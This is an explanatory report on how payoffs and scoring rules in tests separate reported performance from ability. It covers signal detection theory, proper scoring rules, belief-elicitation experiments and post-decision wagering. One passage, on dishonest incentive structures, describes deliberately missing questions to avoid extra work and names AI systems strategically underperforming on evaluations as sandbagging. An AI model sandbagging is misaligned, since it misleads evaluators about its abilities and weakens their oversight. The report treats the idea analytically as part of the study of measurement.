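# How rewards and penalties in a test separate reported performance from ability

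## Why can two people who know the same thing score differently?

A test estimates ability indirectly, from reported performance: the answers, statements of confidence, refusals to answer, and the score computed from them. Ability here means what a person or an AI system can do on a task when trying its best. What people report depends on what they know and on the reward or penalty for each possible answer, so two people with the same knowledge can give quite different answers.

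Psychologists, economists and, more recently, evaluators of language models have all encountered the gap between ability and reported performance. Signal detection theory, a mathematical model of decisions on uncertain evidence, describes it most exactly. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* traces the model to work in the 1950s on signals passing through noisy communication channels. Psychologists adopted it to study sight and hearing, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, consider it applicable to any area of psychology in which people must tell two types of stimulus apart, such as a tone and silence, or a face seen before and a new one.

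### Evidence, sensitivity and the criterion

Landy gives the example of trying to tell whether someone is in the street on a foggy night, when you hear something like footsteps and half see a shape. The theory assumes that the brain combines all of this into one number, the strength of the evidence. That number varies even when the facts are the same, because fog shifts and nerve cells respond a little differently to identical stimuli. It is higher on average when someone is there (a "signal") than when no one is ("noise"), but the bell curves showing how often each value occurs in the two cases overlap. A value in the overlap could have come from either case, so even a careful person will make some errors.

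Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the means of the two curves divided by their shared standard deviation. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the evidence is useless. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, describe sensitivity as an observer's overall ability to distinguish different states of the world. It is the natural measure of ability in a yes-or-no task.

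In the model, the observer says "yes" whenever her evidence exceeds a set level, called the criterion. A "yes" is a hit if the signal was there and a false alarm if it wasn't; a "no" is a miss if the signal was there and a correct rejection if it wasn't. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms, and raising it reduces both, without changing how good her evidence is.

Write H for the hit rate (the share of signal trials that draw a "yes") and F for the false-alarm rate (the share of noise trials that do). The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then, in the form that Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, use:

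d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here c is the criterion, measured from the midpoint between the two curves. Zero is neutral, and a positive value means reluctance to say "yes". (Landy measures from the middle of the noise curve, which makes his values larger by half of d′.) Landy works through an observer who scores 47 hits on 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms on 60 noise trials. The hit and false-alarm rates are 0.783 and 0.35. Their z-values are 0.784 and −0.385, so d′, their difference, is 1.169. Measured from the midpoint, c is −0.20, a slight bias towards saying "yes".

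Separating sensitivity from criterion requires both the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F). Percentage correct, which the University of Birmingham gives as 0.5 + (H − F)/2, combines the two rates into a single figure, so sensitivity and criterion can no longer be separated. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* likewise says that observed accuracy in general reflects both how well the evidence separates two states and how cautious the person is about responding.

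### What an error costs

Where should the observer put her criterion? That depends on the payoff matrix, a table of what each response earns or costs under each true state of affairs. Take these two, in points per trial:

| Outcome | Symmetric schedule | Costly false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | +1 | +1 |
| Miss | −1 | −1 |
| Correct rejection | +1 | +1 |
| False alarm | −1 | −9 |

Let p be the probability that the signal is present, given the evidence. Saying "yes" earns on average p × V(hit) + (1 − p) × V(false alarm), where V is the value in the table. Saying "no" earns p × V(miss) + (1 − p) × V(correct rejection). Provided that a hit is worth more than a miss, a little rearranging shows that "yes" pays at least as well when

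p / (1 − p) ≥ [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)]

The numerator on the right is what the observer has at stake when there is no signal, and the denominator is what she has at stake when there is one. If signal and noise trials are equally common, the odds on the left equal the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under signal than under noise. The right-hand side, which researchers write as β, is then the optimal criterion on that ratio. Dividing the natural logarithm of β by sensitivity, d′, gives the criterion's position on the evidence scale: c = ln β / d′.

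(When one state is commoner than the other, β also has to be multiplied by the odds of noise before any evidence comes in. Landy points out that this puts airport baggage screeners in an awkward position. Bombs are very rare, which argues for a strict criterion, and missing one is a disaster, which argues for a lax one.)

Suppose an observer has a d′ of 1.5 and sees equal numbers of signal and noise trials. Under the symmetric schedule, β is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 1, so the criterion c is 0, midway between the curves. She gets about 77% hits and 23% false alarms. Under the second schedule, β is (1 + 9)/(1 + 1) = 5, and c rises to ln 5 / 1.5, or about 1.07.

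| | Symmetric schedule | Costly false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion ratio β | 1 | 5 |
| Hits | 77% | 37% |
| False alarms | 23% | 3% |
| Accuracy | 77% | 67% |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Her accuracy has dropped by ten percentage points and her hit rate has halved, yet she sees exactly as well as before. She was also right to adopt the strict criterion, which earns her about 20 points per hundred trials under the second schedule. Keeping the neutral criterion would have held her accuracy at 77% but lost her about 36 points, and saying "no" every time would have broken even. If two such observers were ranked by accuracy, the one who faced the −9 penalty would rank lower, even though d′, computed from their hit and false-alarm rates, would be the same for both.

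The missing ten points come from her "no" answers. With β at 5, she says "yes" only when the probability of a signal is at least five-sixths (about 83%). When she judges the probability to be between 50% and 83%, she says "no" even though she thinks the signal is probably there. This happens on about 30% of all trials, and the signal was present on roughly two thirds of those. Researchers who sort trials by what people say they saw face the same problem. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* shows that trials reported as "unseen" carry a stronger signal on average under a strict criterion than under a lax one.

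### Do real observers behave like this?

In *Prior Information Shapes Perceptual Confidence*, 75 participants saw cues about how probable a signal was. Their average criterion was −0.03 after a high-probability cue and 0.70 after a low-probability one, while their sensitivity (d′) did not change reliably. The cues changed probabilities rather than payoffs, but both act on β in the same way in signal detection theory, so payoffs should also be able to shift the criterion without changing sensitivity.

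When payoffs or probabilities are unequal, observers typically move the criterion in the right direction but less far than the model predicts, according to Landy. Researchers call this conservatism and disagree about its cause. People may distort the probabilities, or the noise may not follow a bell curve, in which case the observers could be behaving optimally and the model would be wrong. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* compared several ways of getting people to shift the criterion, all with the same optimal shift, and found that people shifted it less for rewards than for the other methods. The likely explanation it gives is that participants cared more about being right than about earning the most.

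I find that explanation plausible, and it has a consequence for the payoff matrix.

 

An observer sets her criterion by how much each outcome matters to her, whatever rewards and penalties the instructions state. A person who hates being wrong treats every error as worse than the stated penalty makes it.

Two people with the same ability can also score differently under the same rewards because they use different criteria. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which participants told a high tone from a low one, and a correct "high" earned four times as much as a correct "low". People with marked anxiety or low mood had an average d′ of 3.5, and the comparison group had 3.6, so the two groups told the tones apart about equally well. The criterion that would have earned the most was about −0.4, a lean towards answering "high". The comparison group averaged −0.13, and the group with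 anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05. When the experimenters played a tone halfway between the two, the group with anxiety or low mood called it "high" less often than the comparison group did.

All such comparisons use a formula for d′ that assumes two bell curves of equal width. If the widths differ, a change of criterion alone will alter the computed value. It is safer to estimate sensitivity from several criteria for the same person. Landy describes two ways to get them. The tester can change the payoffs between blocks of trials, or have people answer on a five-step confidence scale, which yields four different cut-offs between "yes" and "no". Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each cut-off traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A person's criterion sets her position on the curve that her sensitivity determines.

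### Honest and dishonest incentive structures

An incentive structure is honest if reporting what one knows has the highest expected reward after penalties, and dishonest if some other report has a higher one. These terms describe the incentives and don't judge the test-taker, who may simply be responding to the rules.

Whether a payoff schedule rewards truthful answers depends on the question. Suppose the observer with the −9 penalty has to say which is more likely, signal or noise. When she puts the probability of a signal between 50% and 83%, her expected score is higher if she answers "noise", even though she thinks a signal is more likely. If she is asked instead whether she is at least five-sixths sure of a signal, the same four payoffs give the truthful answer the higher expected score. The problem arises when the tester means to ask the first question but uses payoffs that suit the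 second. A tester could also ask for the probability itself and use a scoring rule that rewards stating it truthfully.

In the cases above, a right answer always earns more than a wrong one, but a schedule can also penalize a good overall result. Suppose the observer answers 100 questions under the symmetric schedule and gets 77 right, for 54 points, but anyone with more than 70 right also receives extra work, which she values at −60. Doing her best leaves her at −6. If she deliberately misses enough questions to finish with exactly 70 right, she keeps 40 points. She is better off getting some questions wrong, even though each question, taken alone, still rewards the correct answer. When an AI system strategically underperforms on an evaluation, researchers call it sandbagging.

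### Goodhart's law, upwards and downwards

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the general idea that a measure becomes unreliable once something depends on it. Goodhart recounts its origin in *Whither Now?* (1997). Around 1970, he and colleagues at the Bank of England found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for replacing direct limits on lending with control through interest rates. After the change in 1971, banks competed hard for deposits, and within a couple of years the broad measure of money had grown far faster than the relationship predicted. A narrower measure, which the Bank was not relying on, remained predictable. Goodhart noticed that in other countries, too, the central bank's preferred measure almost always broke down worst, and he turned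 this observation into what he calls "a jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording of Goodhart's law, which is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The version most people know is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was writing about examination performance in 1997, according to *Goodhart's Law* by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo.

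A measure can also fail without anyone gaming it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of height and basketball skill, which are correlated in general. The correlation weakens at the extreme, so the tallest people are unlikely to be the very best players. The paper's other example is closer to this report's subject. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so makes the number of questions part of the grade. Students then ask questions for the sake of asking, and the class learns less than before.

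In all the stock examples, the measure goes up while the thing it stood for stays the same or gets worse. Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law*, retell how a colonial bounty on cobra skins in India led people to breed cobras, and add body counts in Vietnam and readiness rates for fighter aircraft. But Goodhart's wording allows the regularity to collapse in either direction. In a test, the regularity is that people who can do more score higher. A fine on false alarms weakens it by lowering the scores of people who know the answer but aren't sure enough to risk giving it. A penalty on good results weakens it by lowering the scores of the most able people, since only those able to score well have anything to hold back.

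### Hiding is easier than feigning

Downward distortion is the harder kind to rule out, because an observer can always use less evidence than she has. Suppose the observer with d′ = 1.5 answers as well as she can on a random half of the trials and tosses a coin on the rest. Her hits fall to about 64%, her false alarms rise to about 36%, and her measured d′ falls to 0.7. The d′ measure corrects for a shifted criterion, but it cannot recover evidence she didn't use. A second observer whose true d′ is 0.7, trying her best with a neutral criterion, would produce the same two rates.

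It is much harder to score above one's ability than below it. An observer with d′ = 0 has equal hit and false-alarm rates wherever she sets her criterion, so she can expect to score 50% on a balanced test. Luck helps only on short tests. Someone who guesses will get eight or more out of ten right about one time in eighteen, but the chance of getting 77 or more out of a hundred is below one in ten million.

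People can still inflate a measure when there is a way to raise it without using the ability, as the cobra breeders show. A student may have seen the answers beforehand. On an unbalanced test, high accuracy may require no ability. If 95% of the suitcases are harmless, a screener who waves every one through is right 95% of the time with a d′ of zero. A tester can block many of these routes by using fresh questions and looking at hits and false alarms separately. It is harder to prevent people from scoring below their ability, because they only have to be willing to give a worse answer.

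A high score on a sound test therefore shows that the test-taker has at least that much ability, but a low score doesn't rule out greater ability. How strongly a low score suggests low ability depends on the payoffs. If the honest answer also had the highest payoff, and the test-taker understood that, the simplest explanation is that they lack the ability. But if a false alarm had a payoff of −9, or doing well led to extra work, a capable person would have had good reason to produce the same score.

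## When is the honest report also the best-paid one?

Under the −9 penalty for false alarms, the observer said "no" whether she thought the chance of a signal was 10% or 80%. To learn how sure she is, a tester has to ask for the probability itself and use a payoff schedule that gives her the highest expected payoff for stating her actual estimate, whatever it is.

Meteorologists ran into this problem early because they publish probabilities every day. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier, in 1950, as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a reward or a penalty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster expects to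 do at least as well by stating what she believes as by stating anything else, and as strictly proper if she expects to do better.

Paying every forecaster ten dollars whatever they report is proper, since an honest report earns no less than any other, but it isn't strictly proper, because it gives no one a reason to be honest. *Prediction scores*, the documentation of a statistical software package, calls such a score technically proper and useless.

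### The squared-error score

Brier's rule sets the penalty at (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who reports a 0.7 chance of rain loses 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

Suppose her actual belief is p. She expects rain with probability p, so

expected penalty = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (p − r)²

She cannot change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event and is largest when p is 0.5. She controls only (p − r)², the extra loss she expects from misreporting. It is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, which makes the rule strictly proper. If she believes the probability is 0.7, she expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7 and 0.30 by reporting 1.

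Under the quadratic scoring rule, misreporting a belief lowers the expected score by the square of the difference between the report and the belief. A report that is off by 0.3 loses 0.09 on average, but one that is off by 0.1 loses only 0.01. Small misreports therefore barely lower the expected score, which matters a good deal when real people use the rule.

### The logarithmic score

The other classic rule, which Good proposed in 1952, depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is −ln(r) if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. Setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives p/r = (1 − p)/(1 − r), and the only solution is r = p. Machine-learning researchers call this formula cross-entropy loss.

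The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily than the squared-error score. If a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7 but reports 0.99, her expected logarithmic penalty more than doubles, from 0.61 to 1.39, while her expected squared-error penalty rises only from 0.21 to 0.29. If she reports 1 and the event doesn't happen, her logarithmic penalty is infinite, and no later forecasts can lower her average.

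Forecasters get their best expected score under both rules by reporting honestly, but the rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time, and one forecaster always says 0.99 while another always says 0.75. Under squared error, the overconfident forecaster does better, because her expected penalty exceeds that of a 0.9 forecast by 0.008, compared with 0.023 for the cautious forecaster. Under the logarithmic score, the cautious forecaster does better, with an excess of 0.07 against 0.14. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that unlimited data would not remove such disagreements, so a tester has to decide which kind of error matters more.

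### Two natural rules that fail

A simpler idea is to pay the forecaster r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't. The more probability she puts on the truth, the more she earns, which sounds fair. Her expected payment is

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r

This is a straight line in r. If p is above 0.5, the line slopes upwards and the best report is 1. If p is below 0.5, the best report is 0. Someone with a belief of 0.7 expects 0.58 from the truth and 0.70 from claiming certainty. (The rule is the same as charging her the plain distance between report and outcome. Squaring that distance is what makes the rule honest.)

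Plain accuracy fails in a different way, because it is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose the tester counts a forecast as correct when it puts more than half the probability on what happened. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, every report above 0.5 has a 70% chance of counting as correct. The honest report of 0.7 is among the best, but 0.51 and 1 do equally well.

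Here is what a forecaster with a belief of 0.7 can expect from each rule:

| Report | Squared-error penalty | Logarithmic penalty | Linear reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 (tie broken by a coin) |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Accuracy rewards an honest answer to the question "which is more likely?", but it is poorly suited to judging how sure a forecaster was. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, find this problem in research on locating the source of an epidemic in a network. The methods produce a probability for every possible source, but most papers report only how highly the true source ranked or whether it was among the top few guesses. These measures penalize a method too little for being confident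 and wrong.

### What the honest rules have in common

A graph can show whether a rule is proper. The horizontal axis is the forecaster's belief p, the probability she gives the event, and the vertical axis is her expected reward. Each possible report is a straight line, because it fixes one payment if the event happens and another if it doesn't, and her expected reward is p times the first plus (1 − p) times the second. The rule is proper if, at every belief, no line is higher than the line for the report that matches that belief.

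The highest lines together trace out a convex curve, which bends upwards like a hanging chain, and the line for each report touches the curve where the belief equals the report. Conversely, any convex curve defines a proper rule. The tangent at each point is the line for that report. Its height at the right-hand edge of the graph is the payment if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand edge is the payment if it doesn't. The rule is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches. McCarthy found this characterization in 1956, and Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery proved a general version that also covers forecasts of quantities such as temperature.

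The picture also shows why accuracy and the linear rule fail. For accuracy, the curve is a V with straight arms, and all reports above 0.5 share one line. Under the linear rule, an honest forecaster's expected reward, p² + (1 − p)², curves upwards, but the lines cross the curve instead of just touching it. Replacing them with tangents gives payments of 1 − 2(1 − r)² and 1 − 2r², which are the squared-error score doubled and subtracted from 1.

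So there are as many proper rules as convex curves. Each curve turned upside down measures uncertainty. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) gives the standard pairings of Shannon entropy with the logarithmic score and Gini impurity with the Brier score.

A proper score stays proper if a tester adds a constant to it or multiplies it by a positive number, but dividing it by something that depends on the outcome can make it improper. Meteorologists often publish "skill scores", which compare a forecaster with a reference such as the local historical frequency. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For a single forecast with a reference of 0.2, the skill score divides the forecaster's squared error by the reference's, which is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. An error therefore counts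 sixteen times as heavily when the event doesn't happen, and a forecaster who believes the chance is 50% gets the best expected score by reporting about 6%. The distortion fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### What the theorem assumes

These results assume that the person reporting has a definite probability in mind and cares only about her expected score. The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of rain at 70%, and a prize goes to whichever has the smaller squared error, or is split if they tie. If one reports 0.70, the other can report the same and get half the prize, or report 0.71 and win the whole prize if it rains, which she thinks is 70% likely. The score is still strictly proper, but the forecasters now care about winning rather than their expected score. A similar problem arises when the report also determines how the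 tester will treat the person reporting, because she then has more than her score to consider.

Paying in money can create a subtler incentive to misreport, because people rarely value every extra dollar equally. Suppose a tester pays a forecaster $8 minus $8 times the squared error, and she believes the chance of an event is 0.8. Reporting 0.8 honestly earns her $7.68 if the event happens and $2.88 if it doesn't. If she is risk-averse, so that an extra dollar means more to her when she has little, she will want to narrow that gap, which she can do by moving her report towards 0.5.

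How far she moves depends on how risk-averse she is. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, a standard textbook case, her best report is about 0.74. It pays her $7.45 in the likely case, 23 cents less than the honest report would, and $3.65 in the unlikely case, 77 cents more. This insurance costs her about three cents on average. A tester who reads 0.74 as her belief will conclude that she is less sure than she is.

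Experimenters who used quadratic rules saw reports bunch towards the middle, and many came to blame risk aversion. The remedy was to pay in lottery tickets. Under the binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui published in 2013, the report sets the chance of winning a fixed prize rather than the size of the payment. With a report q, that chance is 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. Since the only possible results are the prize and nothing, a cautious person has no middling sum to prefer. Anyone who prefers a higher overall chance of the prize does best by reporting honestly, however much she dislikes risk.

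For an event with a true probability of 0.8 the percentages work out like this:

| Report | Chance of prize if it happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

### Telling people how the rule pays them

On paper this is about as good as a payment scheme gets. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether it works on people. Their design gets around the usual difficulty, which is that an experimenter can't see what someone believes. They showed students at the University of Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn, told them the chance that a random draw would select the red one (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%), and asked them to state that chance. The right answer was on the screen.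 The prize was 8 dollars, and each student did this in ten rounds. (They went on to draw balls from the selected urn and asked the students to update their answers.)

The experimenters told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. The groups differed in how much the students learned about the numbers behind that statement. One group saw the two winning chances change on the screen as they moved a slider. Another saw no numbers. A third had the numbers plus a calculator that combined the two chances into one, and a fourth read a short description of the payment procedure without any figures. The calculator group had 59 students, and the others had 60 each.

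| What students learned about the payoffs | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Full numbers | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Full numbers and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Description without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Showing students how the scheme rewarded truthful reports roughly doubled the rate of false reports. Only 15% of students who saw the full numbers gave the correct chance in all ten rounds, compared with half of those who had no details. When the true chance wasn't 50%, 28% of the reports from students with the full numbers were too close to 50%, compared with 6% in the group without them.

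Another group started without numbers, but after each round they saw the chance of winning that their answers had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two, so the same people became less truthful as they learned how the scheme paid.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. When the true chance of the red urn is 80%, reporting 70% raises the chance of winning by 15 percentage points if the urn is blue and lowers it by only 5 if it is red. Because red is four times as likely, the false report lowers the overall chance of winning, but a person has to combine the two chances to see that. One participant wrote that "leaving each chance at 75 percent was my best chance" of making money, which is wrong for an 80% urn. The calculator cut false reports at the off-centre chances by 13 points and removed the lean towards the middle, though neither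 the overall reduction nor the one at off-centre chances was statistically conclusive.

Others seem to have understood the trade and liked it anyway, because a guaranteed 75% chance of the prize, whichever urn came up, felt safer. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain this, since students who avoided risk in a separate set of gambles were no more likely to shade their reports. Shading also loses them little money. Strict properness guarantees that the honest report pays best, but not by a large margin. The chance of the prize again falls by (p − r)², so a report that is ten points off lowers it by one percentage point, which is worth eight cents.

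Danz and colleagues then removed any mention of beliefs. They asked 162 participants to choose from the list of lottery pairs and told them the chance that the red ticket would count. Most did not pick the pair that is best in theory, and when the chance was 20%, just over half chose one nearer the middle. Confusion about reporting a probability is an unlikely explanation, since nobody had to report one.

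The result may not generalize fully, because the stakes were small and repeating a number from a screen is an odd task. The effect was weaker when the students had to work out an updated probability: 33% of reports were more than 15 points off with the full numbers, against 25–28% in most of the other conditions. But the problem also occurs with rules other than the lottery rule. In an online test of the older quadratic rule, showing the numbers raised false reports at off-centre chances from 25.6% to 39.2%. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, also found an increase with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which uses a random number to choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed the experimental tests and concluded that the most popular schemes for eliciting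 beliefs discourage truthful reporting.

The bias can also change what researchers conclude. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants weren't given the payoff details, men put their chance of finishing first about 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well did. When participants were given the details, the men's reports moved towards the middle, and the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 4 points. A researcher with only the second set of reports would have found no sign that men were more confident.

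### Telling the truth for less money

The students who saw no payoff details still reported truthfully almost 80% of the time. They could have asked for the exact payment rule at the end, but only one of the 60 did. It is hard to see how incentives they had never seen could have influenced their reports. They may have believed the experimenters' assurance, or they may just have answered the question.

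Plenty of evidence shows that people answer honestly even when they earn less by doing so. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies with 44,390 participants in 47 countries, all using the same basic design. A person rolls a die or tosses a coin in private, reports the result, and receives more money for a higher report. Nobody else sees the result, so no one can catch an individual liar. The top report pays best whatever the die shows, so someone who cared only about money would always make it.

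The experimenters can't tell who lied, but they know what honest reports would average. Abeler and colleagues put all the studies on one scale, on which 0 is the average payoff of an honest group and 1 is the payoff if everyone claims the maximum. The actual average was 0.234, so people gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For a die that pays a dollar per spot, that would mean an average payoff of about $4.09, compared with $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone claimed a six.

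Higher stakes barely changed the average. The most a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, and each extra dollar changed it by at most 0.005 points. Participants also didn't become less honest when they repeated the task. But 50 dollars is little compared with a job or a professional licence, so these studies can't establish what people do when much more is at stake.

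Many of those who lied did not claim the highest payoff. In nearly all of the studies with a six-sided die, people reported the second-highest result more often than chance would predict, which makes sense if they wanted some of the money without looking like cheats. Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants. People exaggerated less when a computer made the draw and the experimenters could see the true result, even though the payoffs were the same. Only two of the explanations the researchers tested fitted all the data, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to appear honest.

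These results fit with the urn experiment better than they first seem to, because an aversion to lying can't prevent a distortion that doesn't feel like a lie. Someone who rolls a two and says "six" knows that she is lying, but someone who reads "80%" and moves a slider to 70% may see it as a cautious bet. Among the students with full payoff numbers, 85% misreported at least once, yet 70% agreed afterwards that they had always given their most accurate guess, so at least 55% did both. Some may have been covering up or had forgotten a slip, but it looks as though many did not see what they had done as untruthful.

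A tester can therefore use algebra to establish whether a schedule rewards honesty, but needs an experiment to establish whether the reports are honest. Danz and colleagues suggest running the scheme with and without its payoff details, on a question whose answer the tester already knows. If people are less truthful when they see the payoff details, the incentives are distorting their reports. They also suggest asking for less information. A researcher who only needs to know whether someone puts a chance above 30% can ask that instead of asking for the exact figure, with payoffs that make an untruthful answer clearly worse.

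## Do people report less than they know when errors are costly?

The students in the urn experiment could read the right answer off a screen, and misreporting it cost them a few cents. Most tests are harder because people half know an answer, or know it without being sure, and must decide whether to commit to it when a mistake will lose them money or marks. If they hold back, the tester sees the same low bet or blank space as for someone who knew nothing.

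### Betting on one's own answers

Psychologists ran into this problem while studying consciousness. To find out whether people can know something without being aware of it, they needed one measure of what people know and another of how sure they are. In 2007 Persaud, McLeod and Cowey proposed using bets as the second measure. In their method, post-decision wagering, a participant answers a question, such as whether a faint shape appeared on a screen, and then bets a small or a large sum that she was right. She wins the sum if she was right and loses it if she was wrong. Persaud and colleagues concluded that if she answers correctly more often than chance but fails to bet high on her correct answers, she isn't aware that those answers are correct.

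Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, explains why he preferred bets to questions. People asked to describe what they know leave things out because they are unsure, can't find the words or don't want to risk being wrong. Confidence ratings avoid some of these problems, but "eight out of ten" means different things to different people, and nobody has much reason to rate carefully. A bet requires no words like "aware" or "confident". *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review of ways to measure awareness, also claims that wanting to win money should lead people to use knowledge they would otherwise withhold because they have little confidence in it.

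The best-known participant was GY, a man with blindsight who could accurately judge what appeared in one half of his visual field without being aware of seeing anything there. He could bet 1 or 2 on each judgement. For stimuli in the blind half, he chose the higher bet after only 48% of his correct answers, about what random betting would produce. Healthy volunteers did something similar with letter strings such as XMTVR, which followed a complicated set of rules. After memorizing some examples, they did better than chance at telling which new strings obeyed the rules, but they did not consistently bet high when they were right.

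### A low bet may only be a cautious one

Suppose a bettor thinks she has a probability p of being right and bets a sum W. Her average winnings are

pW − (1 − p)W = (2p − 1)W

This is positive whenever p is above 0.5, and then a larger bet earns more on average. In a task with two possible answers, anyone who gives the answer she thinks more likely has a p of at least 0.5. If p is exactly 0.5, both bets earn nothing on average. Someone who cared only about her average winnings would therefore never have a reason to prefer the low bet, even when she was nearly guessing.

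So why do people bet low at all? Schurger and Sher suggested in 2008 that they do it out of loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. If a bettor weights losses λ times as heavily as gains, the bet is worth pW − λ(1 − p)W to her, which is positive only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.5 at λ = 1, as before, and 0.73 at λ = 2.74, the average in a later experiment. A bettor with λ = 2.74 who is 70% sure of her answer will bet low, even though she knows she is probably right.

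The effect on the awareness measure is large. An observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 and a neutral criterion gives the right answer 69% of the time. If she uses all of her evidence when she bets, but requires 73% confidence to bet high, she will bet high after only 44% of her correct answers, which is lower than GY's figure. Her bets do reflect what she knows, because she bets high after 21% of her wrong answers, but a researcher who looked only at the 44% would miss this.

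Clifford and colleagues made a related objection, showing that a signal detection model could reproduce GY's results even if his answers and his bets rested on the same evidence. Persaud replied that GY would then have used the same evidence profitably in his answers and unprofitably in his bets, which Persaud found hard to explain unless GY lacked awareness. But loss aversion seems to explain it well enough. If a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" cost the same, the more likely answer is the better one however much a person hates losing. Loss aversion can still affect his bets, because betting less reduces the possible loss in exchange for a smaller possible gain.

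### What happens when the bets get bigger

Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, tested the objection by changing the stakes while keeping the stimuli the same. Changing the stakes can change a person's threshold only if their values curve. If they have a fixed loss weight and otherwise straight-line values, the sum W cancels out of the formula above, and the threshold is the same whether the high bet is £1 or £10.

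Suppose that each additional pound of winnings pleases a bettor a little less than the one before, while the pain of losing grows more nearly in proportion to the sum. Raising the high bet then adds more to the pain of losing than to the pleasure of winning. To put numbers on it, let a gain of x pounds be worth x to the power 0.7 and a loss cost 2.74 times x to the power 0.9. With a low bet of 50p, she needs to be 77% sure before she prefers a £1 bet and 82% sure before she prefers a £10 bet. (The two powers are only illustrative. Fleming and Dolan fitted curves of this kind to each participant's choices.)

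Thirteen people each completed 1,440 trials in two sessions on consecutive days. On each trial a string of four letters appeared briefly at one of four places on the screen, behind a heavy visual mask, and the participant had to say whether it was a word. The non-words were real words with a vowel changed, so they looked and sounded plausible. Fleming and Dolan first found how long each person needed to see the letters to be right 79% of the time. They then showed the letters for all, 80% or half of that time, which gave three levels of visibility.

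After each answer, the participant placed a low or high bet that it was right. The low bet was always 50p, and the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block of trials. The experimenters settled only one randomly chosen bet from each block, which made the larger sums affordable, and participants knew this when they bet.

As the high bet grew, participants chose it less often after correct answers. The effect was about the same at all three levels of visibility, including when the letters were easiest to see. Sensitivity in the word task stayed constant as the stakes changed, so people saw the letters equally well in the £1 and £10 blocks. By the original reasoning, they would have seemed less aware of the same stimuli only because the stakes were higher.

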